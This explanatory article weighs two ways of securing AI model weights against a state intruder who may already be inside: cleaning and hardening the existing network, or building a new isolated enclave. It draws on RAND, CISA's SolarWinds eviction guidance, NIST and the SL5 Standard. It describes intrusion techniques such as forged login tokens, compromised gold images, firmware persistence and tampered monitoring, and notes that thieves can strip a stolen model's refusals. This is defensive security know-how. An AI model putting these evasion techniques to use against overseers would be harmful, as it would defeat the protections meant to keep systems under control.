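# Building a new isolated enclave or hardening a network that may already be compromised

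## What are the two ways to secure a lab that may already be compromised?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. A thief pays only to run the model, and also escapes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work, explained in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that nobody monitors a stolen copy and its new owner can train the built-in refusals away.

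Most advice on protecting model weights is about keeping intruders out. A developer has a harder problem if a foreign intelligence service may have got into its network some time ago without anyone noticing. The developer can search and repair that network, or it can build a separate one for the weights and stop relying on the old one.

### An AI developer's network

Much of an AI developer's infrastructure is similar to any technology company's. Staff use office IT, which includes laptops, email, chat and shared documents. Engineers keep their software in code repositories, and a build system turns the code into programs that run elsewhere. The unusual part is the research cluster, which has thousands of specialised chips in a data centre where researchers train models and run experiments. Training produces weights, which the developer stores on servers close to the chips.

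The weights are kept in several places, though. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on finished models, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers use over the internet, and copies that other organisations run on their own machines. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on weight security, said in a talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that researchers also still sometimes kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected developers to scale back.

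The identity system connects all of this. It issues each employee an account, checks the password and the second factor, and then sends the employee's browser a token, a string of characters that other systems accept as proof of the check. The code repository and the cluster do not repeat the check, so they rely on whatever produced the token.

Security engineers use the term root of trust for a component or person that all the other checks assume is trustworthy. Examples include the key that signs tokens and the build system, whose programs look legitimate even if someone inserted malicious code during the build. The few administrators who can change either one are also roots of trust.

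A foothold is any access that an intruder keeps in a network, such as a stolen account, altered software, or an employee whom an intelligence service has recruited. Intruders who plan to stay tend to want several, in case the defenders find one. Dwell time is how long the intruder stays before the defenders notice. Eviction is the planned removal of the intruder together with every foothold. Most of the difficulty is in removing every one, because an intruder who loses nine footholds out of ten still has access and now knows that somebody is looking.

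### Repairing the old roots of trust or replacing them

Hardening means improving the security of an existing environment while staff keep using it. If a developer suspects an intruder, hardening must also include searching for the intruder and evicting them. The identity system, machines, code and people all stay, as do the old roots of trust, and the security team fixes any problems it finds.

A clean-slate enclave is a separate environment with new hardware, new accounts, freshly built software and vetted staff. It shares no trust with the old network, so having authority there gives an account, key, software update or administrator no authority in the enclave. An enclave may also have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world, but an air gap alone doesn't make a clean-slate enclave. If a developer disconnected its current cluster from the internet, the cluster would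 be air-gapped but would still have the same machines, accounts and administrators.

To see why the roots matter, suppose an intruder has copied the key that signs login tokens. The security team discovers the break-in and resets every password, but the intruder can still sign valid tokens in any employee's name without one. The team then replaces the key, using an administrator's laptop that the intruder also controls, and the intruder copies the new key. Both repairs were correct, but they failed because each depended on something the intruder already controlled.

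Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000 staff and one training cluster, and that 50 of those staff need to work directly with the weights. The two paths would treat its network as follows.

| Part of the network | Hardening | Clean-slate enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Same system, with new passwords and signing keys | New system that has never accepted a login from the old one |
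| Accounts | The same 1,000, fewer of them with access to weights | 50 new accounts |
| Laptops | Same machines; the team reinstalls or replaces suspect ones | New machines, used only for enclave work |
| Code | Same repositories, after a review | Only the code the 50 need, reviewed and rebuilt on new machines |
| Training cluster | Same chips and servers | New chips and servers; the old cluster no longer handles protected weights |
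| Weights | Stay where they are, in fewer copies | New models train inside; old weights stay out or come in as inspected data |
| Staff | Same people, under closer monitoring | 50 vetted people; the other 950 have no access |

Under hardening, the developer removes credentials, malicious software and surplus permissions, betting that its search found everything that mattered. Under the clean-slate path, it stops using its old cluster for the most valuable work, and 950 people lose access to that work. It bets that nothing it moves into the enclave carries the old compromise. The 950 keep their email and old laptops. Their network still needs protecting because it holds plenty that a spy would want to read, but the security of new weights no longer depends on it.

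Neither path recovers what an intruder has already taken. If the intruder copied last year's model, even a perfect eviction won't get that copy back. Both paths protect what the developer makes or changes from now on, which is a reason to care more about protecting the next model than the current one.

The staff row matters because people are the one root of trust that a developer cannot buy new. In a thought experiment from Nevo, a chief executive picks 50 employees and is 98% confident of each that he or she would not steal the weights. If the 50 cases are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of at least one theft. By the same formula, the chance of a theft is about one in three with 20 people at 98%, and about one in ten with 50 people at 99.8%. Nobody has measured the 98%, which is Nevo's example, and employees'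 loyalties are not independent when one intelligence service is trying to recruit several of them. Still, the calculation shows how having fewer people and vetting them better each reduce the risk. Hardening can also shorten the access list, but it cannot easily take back the access that people on the old list had for the past three years, or undo whatever they changed.

### Between the two

Many real plans will fall between the two. A developer might rebuild its identity system from scratch and keep the cluster. It might instead wipe the cluster, reinstall all the software and create new accounts. This avoids buying new chips but keeps the old chips' firmware, the low-level software inside a device that an ordinary reinstallation doesn't touch. Or it might buy all new machines but let staff log in with their usual office accounts to avoid the inconvenience of a second set. This last plan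 looks the most like an enclave from the outside, but in one respect it is the weakest, because whoever controls the office identity system can log in to the new machines.

One can classify such a plan by checking, for each root of trust, whether someone with complete control of the old network could use it to control the new one. If they could, the developer has kept that root and must harden it. A full clean-slate enclave is designed so that none of its roots would allow this.

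A developer can also do both at once. An enclave takes time to build, and the developer's current weights need protection in the meantime, so a developer that chooses the enclave will almost certainly harden the old network during construction.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The level of security either path must provide depends on who the intruder is. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attack each should withstand.

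| Category | What the attackers have | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
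| OC4, standard operations by leading states' services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
| OC5, the same services' top priorities | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

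RAND deliberately made the wording more cautious towards the bottom of the table, where SL5 is a level at which a claim of safety would be plausible. The OC categories describe operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful. A developer facing a state intruder therefore needs at least SL4, and SL5 if the developer's weights are a top priority for that state. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI developers, and reports that they agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5.

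RAND specifies that OC1 and OC2 attackers, and the outside groups in OC3, begin with no access to the organisation. It drops that condition for OC4, and describes OC5 operations as drawing on infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. The scale therefore allows for a state that already has access when an operation begins.

The scale dates from 2024 and people still use it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprints both sets of definitions unchanged and extends the scale from weights to research know-how. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, takes its name from the top level. According to the group's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice for leading AI developers does not reach SL5, and the group aims to let US developers switch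 to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

### Why an intruder may already be inside

The best official evidence on how long intruders can stay in a network comes from outside the AI industry. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. They reported indications that the group had kept access and footholds in the networks of some US critical infrastructure operators for at least five years (CISA, 2024).

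The agencies also explained that Volt Typhoon could stay so long because it logs in with valid accounts and lives off the land, which means it uses administrative tools already on the victim's machines and leaves little foreign software for a scanner to find. The same text, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, adds that the group studies each target before breaking in and keeps devoting resources to its access afterwards.

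Comparing an infrastructure operator to an AI developer could mislead in either direction. A leading developer probably has better security staff than many utilities, but it also holds something that a state could use immediately.

Russian hackers had access for less time but got into many more places when they slipped a backdoor into updates to SolarWinds software, which customers ran on their networks. In Nevo's account, the backdoor reached 18,000 organisations, the hackers picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, and investigators later estimated that the hackers had gone undetected for about 14 months. Microsoft and the security firm FireEye were among the 200, so technical competence alone does not prevent such a breach.

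RAND generalises from such cases that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years. This is better read as expert judgement than as a measurement, because the source RAND cites is its own earlier study of a related question, how long secret software flaws stay secret. RAND's other argument is stronger. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any count of detected intrusions will be too low.

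### What is public about intrusions at AI developers

The public record of intrusions at AI developers is short. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known tie to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but made no public announcement.

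In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed another incident. A hacking group called TeamPCP had tampered with TanStack, a set of free software components that many web developers use, and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), OpenAI said that the attack affected only some of the repositories those two employees could open, and that no user data or intellectual property was lost. The attackers did not steal a publishing password. Their code took over TanStack's own release process partway through a build, so the malicious versions were published through the legitimate channel, according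 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. OpenAI's machines accepted those versions because a root of trust had failed at a supplier.

In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron, working with Anthropic's Claude models, got further into the code by exploiting a bug in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that they found login tokens on the forum server that also worked on ChatGPT. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, and through an employee's ChatGPT account the researchers could read files in a private repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that this repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though they did not think it holds the weights. The researchers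 proposed a harmless change to a documentation file as proof and stopped there. OpenAI confirmed "limited reads" and revoked the tokens.

A customer discussion forum is about as far from the weights as any system an AI developer runs. An attacker could get from the forum to private code because the same login worked on several systems.

OpenAI responded by hardening on a large scale. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had pulled 25% of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and they had found and fixed serious issues. He did not say whether the engineers had also found any sign of earlier intruders.

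Insiders have also taken or leaked sensitive material. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Judging by its references, the models came from Meta and Mistral. We can learn little about break-ins from these leaks.

None of these accounts attributes an intrusion to a state. Unlike the statements above, the claim that a foreign service is already inside the leading developers is therefore an inference. It is based on three premises: states want the weights, states have stayed for years in other networks, and the developers' defences are not built to stop them. The third got some support in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to the Reuters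 summary in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. In May 2025, Thiergart similarly estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few doing some SL4 work and some far behind.

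A security level rating describes how hard a network is to break into, but doesn't show whether anyone has already done so. By definition, though, a standard state operation could well penetrate an SL3 network. If the top state services can each run more than 100 such operations a year, a developer at SL3 has no good grounds for assuming that none of them targeted its network.

The obvious response is to search systems for signs that an intruder is or has been present. This is called a compromise assessment, and RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes frequent ones. Finding such signs is very informative, but finding none is less so, because the intruders who matter most here log in with real accounts and use the victim's own tools. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a state intruder at 30%, and its search would catch such an intruder 60% of the time. After a clean result, the chance is still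 about 15%. The 30% and 60% are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate, since it depends on how well the intruder hides.

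## How is a compromised network cleaned and hardened in place?

Much of the public method for evicting a state intruder comes from the SolarWinds case. In its emergency directive *ED 21-01* of 13 December 2020, CISA ordered US civilian departments to disconnect Orion, the SolarWinds product that carried the backdoor. CISA then sorted their networks into three categories. Category 1 networks had never run the malicious versions of Orion. Category 2 networks had run them, but investigators could show that the hackers had gone no further. In Category 3 networks, there was evidence that the hackers had gone further.

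Category 3 networks needed an eviction, and CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (May 2021) lists the steps. Departments had until 16 July 2021 to finish, seven months after the first directive. CISA encourages private organisations to use the same steps. An AI developer may not run the Microsoft products the guidance covers, but the reasoning applies to any network with a central login system.

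### Mapping what the intruder could reach

The security team first has to stop discussing the clean-up on the network it is about to clean. CISA tells agencies to use separate channels for all plans and documents, since an intruder with access to staff email could read an eviction plan sent that way.

The team then identifies the trust boundary, the set of systems that accept the same logins or otherwise trust each other. For this purpose, CISA defines a network as all the machines that share a logical trust, or any account credentials, with the affected Orion servers. Physical location doesn't matter, so a cloud service on another continent is inside the boundary if it accepts the company's single sign-on.

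Next, the team traces credentials outwards from each machine the intruder is known to have controlled. Suppose one is a monitoring server that holds an administrator's password. That administrator's account has logged in to 40 other servers, which hold the credentials of ten more administrators. After two steps, the list of credentials the intruder could have reached may cover most of the company. If an agency can't confirm that all of this activity was harmless, CISA tells it to assume that the intruder has the most powerful credentials on the affected server.

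The SolarWinds hackers often reached that level. According to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, in some networks they stole the certificate that signs login tokens and used it to forge tokens that let them into Microsoft's cloud services without a password or second factor. They also registered new trusted domains in the cloud login system, which then accepted logins from an identity provider they had added.

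CISA says that fixing individual machines and accounts will probably not remove an intruder who has administrator credentials or can forge tokens. It advises the organisation to treat everything inside the identity trust boundary as compromised and to rebuild its identity and trust services. Because such an intruder is so capable, CISA considers a full rebuild of the environment the safest action in many cases. Even the standard guide to cleaning in place therefore recommends something close to starting again in the worst cases, although the rebuild can reuse the old machines, data and staff.

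The team finishes its preparation by making the network harder to move around in. It deletes firewall rules that nobody can justify, limits connections between workstations, and stops the servers that manage accounts from browsing the web. It checks the settings of network devices, including those that would load only at the next restart. It also asks staff to leave their laptops switched on, because a laptop that is off during the eviction will miss the changes and may bring back an old foothold. CISA suggests confining any laptops that miss the changes to a small separate network until the team has checked them.

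### Three to five days offline

The eviction begins when the organisation disconnects its network from the internet. CISA expects the network to stay disconnected for three to five days. During that time, an intruder abroad can't send commands or respond to the team's actions, although malicious software already inside keeps running until the team removes it.

| Step, in CISA's order | What the intruder loses |
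|---|---|
| Disconnect from the internet | Remote control of the footholds |
| Reset the account behind all login tickets, twice | The ability to forge tickets |
| Delete known malware and backdoors | The footholds that the team found |
| Check network devices' firmware and reload it where possible | Altered routers and switches |
| Remove second factors that nobody can account for | Logins through a device the intruder enrolled |
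| Rebuild and reinstall systems | Software hidden on their disks |
| Take back control of administrator accounts | Broad rights and shared passwords |
| Replace passwords, keys and other secrets | Copied credentials |
| Separate the cloud from the office login system and clean it | The route from the office network into the cloud |
| Clear address caches and restart every machine | Programs that live only in memory |
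| Verify every step | Anything the team skipped |

Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks, protects its login tickets with a key that comes from the password of one special account. Anyone with that key can create a valid ticket for any user. The team has to reset the password twice because Active Directory still accepts tickets made with the previous password's key. The first reset has to reach every server before the team starts the second, and this can take a long time in a large network.

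The team cleans the machines, then takes back the administrator accounts, and only then replaces the secrets. If it replaced the passwords first, the intruder's software could record the new ones as staff typed them. During the eviction, CISA also has the machines change their own passwords every two or three days instead of the usual 30. In the cloud, administrators secure the privileged accounts before revoking existing login tokens, so that an intruder can't use one of those accounts to issue new tokens.

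Under CISA's rule, a team reinstalls a machine if a known malicious action altered it, but may be able to leave it alone if the intruder read its data and there is no sign of alteration. The rule therefore works worst against intruders such as Volt Typhoon, who leave few signs of alteration.

Disconnection is a serious problem for a company whose customers reach its models over the internet. CISA allows an organisation to take only the compromised accounts and connected machines offline if it can authoritatively identify all of them. But CISA warns that when an intruder has many stolen credentials, their activity often looks like normal use. A developer could use this exception to keep its public service running, but only if it were very confident in its search.

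### Why the clean-up has to happen all at once

Suppose an intruder has a backdoor on one server, a copied administrator password and a copy of the certificate that signs login tokens. The security team finds and deletes the backdoor. The intruder sees that the server has stopped responding, forges an administrator's token and installs a different backdoor on a machine the team has already checked. The team has lost its only lead, and the intruder knows which tools the team can detect.

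If the team instead finds all three before disconnecting the network, the intruder loses everything at once and can't respond. This is why CISA insists on separate communications and a fixed order. MeriTalk quotes Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, as saying that organisations have struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the right order.

Waiting is risky because the intruder keeps working while the team investigates. For most corporate secrets, a few more weeks of spying adds a little to the loss, but a thief needs to copy model weights only once. A developer that suspects an intruder could take the weights offline immediately and risk alerting the intruder, or leave the weights in place and risk losing them. Taking them offline early looks like the better choice if the weights are what the developer most wants to protect, even though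 doing so makes it harder to fully evict the intruder from the rest of the network. CISA gave departments 90 days to finish after any later discovery but did not say how much of that time the investigation should take.

### Watching after the network reconnects

Before reconnecting, the security team reports to senior leaders on what it completed, what it did not and what risk it assumes remains. The leaders then decide whether they are confident enough to go back online. Any new footholds the team discovered during the eviction would add further steps.

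For the next 60 days, the organisation requires administrators to use dedicated workstations for administrative work, gives them powerful rights only for limited periods, and lets them connect remotely only from listed machines. CISA warns that this will probably disrupt normal business. It also tells agencies to collect detailed records from their most valuable machines and accounts, and to keep watching closely for hours, days and weeks, because these hackers had shown "extreme patience".

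Monitoring a network after evicting an intruder depends on knowing what normal administration looks like. According to CISA, comparing administrators' behaviour with that norm, and counting how often each action occurs, is often the only way to notice something wrong. But a norm learned from a compromised network can include the intruder's activity. If the intruder has logged in every Tuesday night for a year, software trained on that year's records will treat Tuesday-night logins as normal.

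Eric Goldstein, who then led CISA's cybersecurity work, wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the process aimed to "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder keeps a foothold. An agency that completed every step had good reason to be more confident that the hackers were gone, but it had no test that could prove it.

### Tailored eviction plans since 2025

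In July 2025 CISA released a free tool that builds a plan for evicting a particular intruder. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes its two parts, a web application called Playbook-NG and a database of countermeasures called COUN7ER. Defenders enter the techniques they have seen the intruder use, either in the terms of the standard catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, or in their own words, and the tool assembles matching countermeasures. The database contains more than 100 countermeasures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*. CISA paid the non-profit MITRE to develop the tool and says it can produce a plan within minutes.

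This changes how a team prepares, since the 2021 guidance covered one group of hackers and one set of products, and defenders elsewhere had to adapt it by hand. However, the tool builds its plan from the team's findings, so it can't account for a technique the team has missed. Several steps of the 2021 guidance don't depend on findings. For example, the team replaces every account's password whether or not it has evidence that the account was compromised. A developer that suspects a capable state intruder would do well to use the tool for the footholds it knows about and keep the blanket resets for any it hasn't found.

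### What hardening does with an intruder inside

Eviction removes only what the team has found, so hardening has to limit the damage from anything the team missed and from the next intruder. Ron Ross of NIST, the US standards agency, has argued for years that defenders concentrate too much on keeping attackers out. In CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*, he said that complex systems will always have a practically unlimited supply of unknown vulnerabilities, and that resilience therefore starts with assuming that the system is compromised.

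NIST's strictest requirements of this kind for companies are in Special Publication 800-172, which covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026, and NIST lists expanded requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains among the changes. Federal agencies choose which requirements to put in a contract, and NIST does not expect them to include every one. An AI developer has no general duty to meet these requirements but could adopt them voluntarily. The final public draft (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) describes an opponent who keeps footholds for a long time and adapts to the defence, and its requirements are meant to limit the effects of both detected and undetected compromises.

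**Segmentation** divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them. Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021) quotes Ross comparing it to a house in which the burglars have got through the front door but "every room inside has either a vault or a safe". An intruder in one segment has to break into the next, which takes time and gives defenders more chances to notice. The draft's example is an aircraft whose flight controls are on a different network from the passengers' films. An AI developer could separate its weight servers from office email for the same reason. Segmentation fails if one administrator's account works in every segment, because an intruder who steals it can enter them all.

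**Least privilege** means giving each account only the rights its work requires. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can then reach only what that researcher can. If administrators hold powerful rights for only an hour at a time, a stolen administrator account is useless for most of the day, unless the intruder also controls the system that grants the rights. Software that gives each machine a different local administrator password similarly limits a stolen password to one machine.

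**Hardware-backed login** uses a physical key or smart card with a secret that never leaves the device. It is a strong defence against stolen passwords but a weak one against an intruder who has reached the login system, because a forged token is still enough to log in. CISA also points out that a smart-card account in Active Directory can still have a stored password hash (a scrambled form of a password), which an intruder can use directly to log in.

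**Zero trust**, which NIST set out in Special Publication 800-207 in 2020, drops the idea that a request is safe because it comes from inside the company's network. A policy engine allows or refuses each request based on the user's identity, the state of the device and the resource requested. An intruder who controls one office laptop therefore doesn't automatically gain access to everything it can connect to. Zero trust might also have helped in the OpenAI forum case, if the company had refused the forum's tokens on devices it didn't recognise. But the policy engine becomes a root of trust. Someone who controls it, or who can sign the tokens it accepts, can pass every check, and the SolarWinds hackers could sign such tokens.

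**Periodic refresh** is the most direct response to prior compromise. The team regularly shuts down a system and restarts it from a trusted copy. Ross and Pillitteri note that an organisation doesn't have to find out first whether the system is compromised, which may be difficult or impossible. If a developer reinstalls the servers in its research cluster every night, malicious software on one of them lasts a day at most, even if nobody detects it. A stolen account still works after the refresh, though, so the intruder can log in again. Replacing credentials closes that gap, and the refresh removes malicious software that new credentials would leave in place, provided that the trusted copy and the login system are themselves sound.

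Ross and Pillitteri also caution that defenders should not assume any of these effects is complete, including the ones with names such as "expunge".

### When the reference copy is compromised

Many organisations rebuild machines from a gold image, a protected reference copy of software that they also use to check running copies. If they made the image while the intruder controlled the original system, the image contains the backdoor, and so does every machine rebuilt from it. Comparing those machines with the image won't reveal the backdoor because both contain it. Backups have the same problem, so in the SolarWinds case CISA told agencies to label and isolate backups of the malicious versions so that nobody would restore one by accident.

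A team can avoid rebuilding from a compromised system image by using one made before the break-in, but it must know when the break-in happened. That date is hard to establish after a long intrusion, such as those by the SolarWinds hackers or Volt Typhoon. If a company dates the break-in a month too late, it may rebuild everything from a compromised image.

Defenders say they should rebuild from trusted sources outside the affected network. Agencies that CISA allowed to bring Orion back needed a new operating system and a fresh installation from trusted media. The NIST draft lists write-once media and offline storage as examples of trusted sources. Teams can also check software against the supplier's published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

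This works well if the intruder tampered with the customer's copy, but it doesn't help if the intruder tampered with the supplier's. The SolarWinds hackers put their code into Orion during the company's own build process, so a customer who compared the update with the official version would have found no difference. CISA therefore barred agencies from reinstalling Orion until it gave further guidance, and the US National Security Agency examined the new version and verified that the malicious code was gone.

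Even then, CISA told agencies that some risk remained. The hackers had long had access to the build process and probably knew the product's code well. CISA thought they were likely in a strong position to find vulnerabilities unrelated to the backdoor, which would remain after it was removed. An AI developer has the same problem if an intruder has read its source code, because deleting every altered file doesn't take away what the intruder learned about the code's weaknesses.

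The developer also can't get a clean copy of most of its own software from an outside supplier, because its training code, internal tools and cluster settings exist only in its own repositories. It can instead review every change made since the earliest plausible date of the break-in, then build the reviewed code independently on two sets of machines and compare the results. Matching builds are good evidence that neither set of machines inserted anything, although a malicious compiler shared by both would defeat the comparison. Only a reviewer can catch a malicious line that an intruder added to the source code under a real engineer's name, because both builds would include it.

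### When the intruder controls the monitoring

Security teams rely on software that monitors machines and records their activity. An intruder with full control of a machine can switch the software off, alter its records or read them to learn what the defenders know. Orion was a monitoring product with access to much of its customers' networks. CISA at first told agencies to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and to rebuild it. By January 2021, CISA had replaced that order with one whose requirements depended on what forensic analysis found in each network. Agencies that could neither do this analysis nor search for the hackers' traces had to assume they had been breached.

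The main defence is to keep monitoring systems separate from the systems they monitor. The NIST draft would have organisations put security tools on physically separate subnetworks, partly so that intruders can't learn the defenders' techniques, and keep audit records on separate systems. CISA required agencies that went back to using Orion to store Orion's records centrally and separately for at least 180 days. An intruder who takes over a server can then falsify the records it sends from that point on, but can't change those it has already sent. Recording network traffic also helps, because a compromised server can't hide its traffic from a separate device that the traffic passes through.

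These measures make it much harder for an intruder to hide evidence of an attack, but someone still has to recognise that evidence. A login to an administrator's account looks the same in a protected record whether the administrator or a thief made it. How long records are kept also matters, since 180 days of records would have covered less than half of the 14 months that the SolarWinds hackers went undetected.

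### When the compromise is below the operating system

Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and infect the new one, because it is stored on separate chips and runs before the operating system starts. An AI cluster has a lot of firmware, in its processors, AI chips, network cards and the small controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely.

For network devices that the SolarWinds server managed, CISA's guidance tells agencies to check the running firmware against the manufacturer's hashes, and recommends loading a known good copy and restarting where possible. The NIST draft requires protecting boot firmware by checking that updates are authentic and blocking unauthorised changes. It also mentions hardware mechanisms that let a machine run only trusted code as it starts.

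If the team asks a device to report its own firmware, malicious firmware can return the expected answer. Reading the chip directly with separate equipment is more reliable, and so is using a security chip that measures the firmware before it runs, if that chip is sound. A developer could check a few hundred servers in these ways. For a cluster with tens of thousands of components, it would probably have to check a sample or buy new hardware for the machines that hold the weights. Buying new hardware is also part of the clean-slate path.

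### When the foothold is an employee

Reinstalling systems and resetting passwords does not remove an employee whom an intelligence service has recruited. That employee receives a new password and security key along with everyone else. If they are on the security team, they may also help plan the eviction, in which case the separate communication channels don't protect the plan.

Defenders respond by limiting what one person can do alone. The NIST draft includes dual authorisation, also known as two-person control, for privileged commands, system changes and the handling of audit records. In Nevo's example of 50 staff who are each 98% trustworthy, the chance of at least one thief is almost two-thirds, but the chance of two or more is about 26%. If copying the weights takes two people's approval, the developer is at risk only if at least two thieves can find each other and approve each other's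 requests. Choosing the approver at random lowers the risk further, since if only two of the 50 are thieves, they would rarely be matched.

The risk is higher if an intelligence service uses one recruited employee to identify a second. Two-person control also fails if approvers agree to requests without reading them, which is likely when there are dozens a day. Developers can make this less likely by keeping such requests rare.

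Technical controls can also help to find a recruited employee. The draft includes requirements to plant false data in files, so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak, and to monitor accounts for unusual use. Recruited employees who steal only what their jobs allow them to see may never trigger either control. Finding them is then a job for personnel investigators and counter-intelligence services, and the network team can do little except keep the number of people with access small.

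## What does a new isolated enclave consist of?

Cleaning a network in place means relying on some of its parts while repairing the others. A new enclave avoids this only if nothing inside it depends on the old network, so its builders need a way to find any such dependencies.

### The clean source principle

The usual rule is the clean source principle. According to Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, everything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Petri, a website for IT administrators, explains that a system may depend on one the organisation trusts more, but not on one it trusts less. A server that holds model weights is therefore only as safe as the least trustworthy thing that controls it.

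Control can be indirect. *Securing Privileged Access* (2022), a set of slides by the UK telecoms standards body NICC about Microsoft's guidance, describes trust as transitive and counts anything that controls an object as a security dependency of that object. Petri's example is a domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory. Its dependencies include the administrators' accounts and their workstations, because someone who controls a workstation can act as the administrator who uses it.

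These chains can be long. Suppose an administrator manages a weight server from an office laptop. A software tool installs updates on that laptop, and a helpdesk employee can reset the password of the account that runs the tool. The helpdesk employee can therefore take over the tool, then the laptop, then the server. Nobody meant to give them that power, and their name isn't on any access list for the weights.

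SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) argues that companies constantly violate this rule because they connect so many identity systems. SpecterOps sells software that maps such chains, so it has an interest in finding them everywhere. However, there is at least one clear example, in which login tokens from OpenAI's community forum also worked on ChatGPT.

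### Building a pristine environment

Microsoft also advises organisations that use Active Directory and suspect a compromise to build a pristine environment, a new installation that has never depended on the old one, and to move their critical assets there without the old accounts. The organisation keeps the old installation for everything else, so it doesn't have to move thousands of users and old applications at once. It can enforce strict rules in the new environment because few people work there.

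The clean source principle determines the order of the work. The team starts with whatever will control everything else, usually a few new workstations that administrators use only for the new environment. They use those workstations to install the new identity servers, then create accounts on those servers. If someone installed the first identity server from an office laptop, the old network would control the enclave from its first day.

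The accounts have to be new because a migrated account can keep access that an intruder gave it. Active Directory gives every account and group an identifier, and migration tools can copy the old identifiers into the migrated account so that its owner can still open old files. If an intruder had added an employee's account to a powerful group, the copied identifiers could give the migrated account that group's access. New accounts start with no rights, and someone has to decide to grant each right.

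The two installations also shouldn't accept each other's logins. Even then, staff can undo the separation by typing their enclave password on an office machine, where an intruder may be recording it, so the enclave needs its own workstations as well as its own accounts.

Finally, the team installs applications fresh from their suppliers and copies across only the data it needs, because each copied item could carry the old compromise into the enclave.

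### The SL5 Standard's air-gapped network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design for an AI enclave. The SL5 Task Force published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and former officials of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so a complete enclave would need many more controls.

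The draft's outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Developers would train models on it, run experiments and use finished models internally. The network can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, if each meets all the requirements. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

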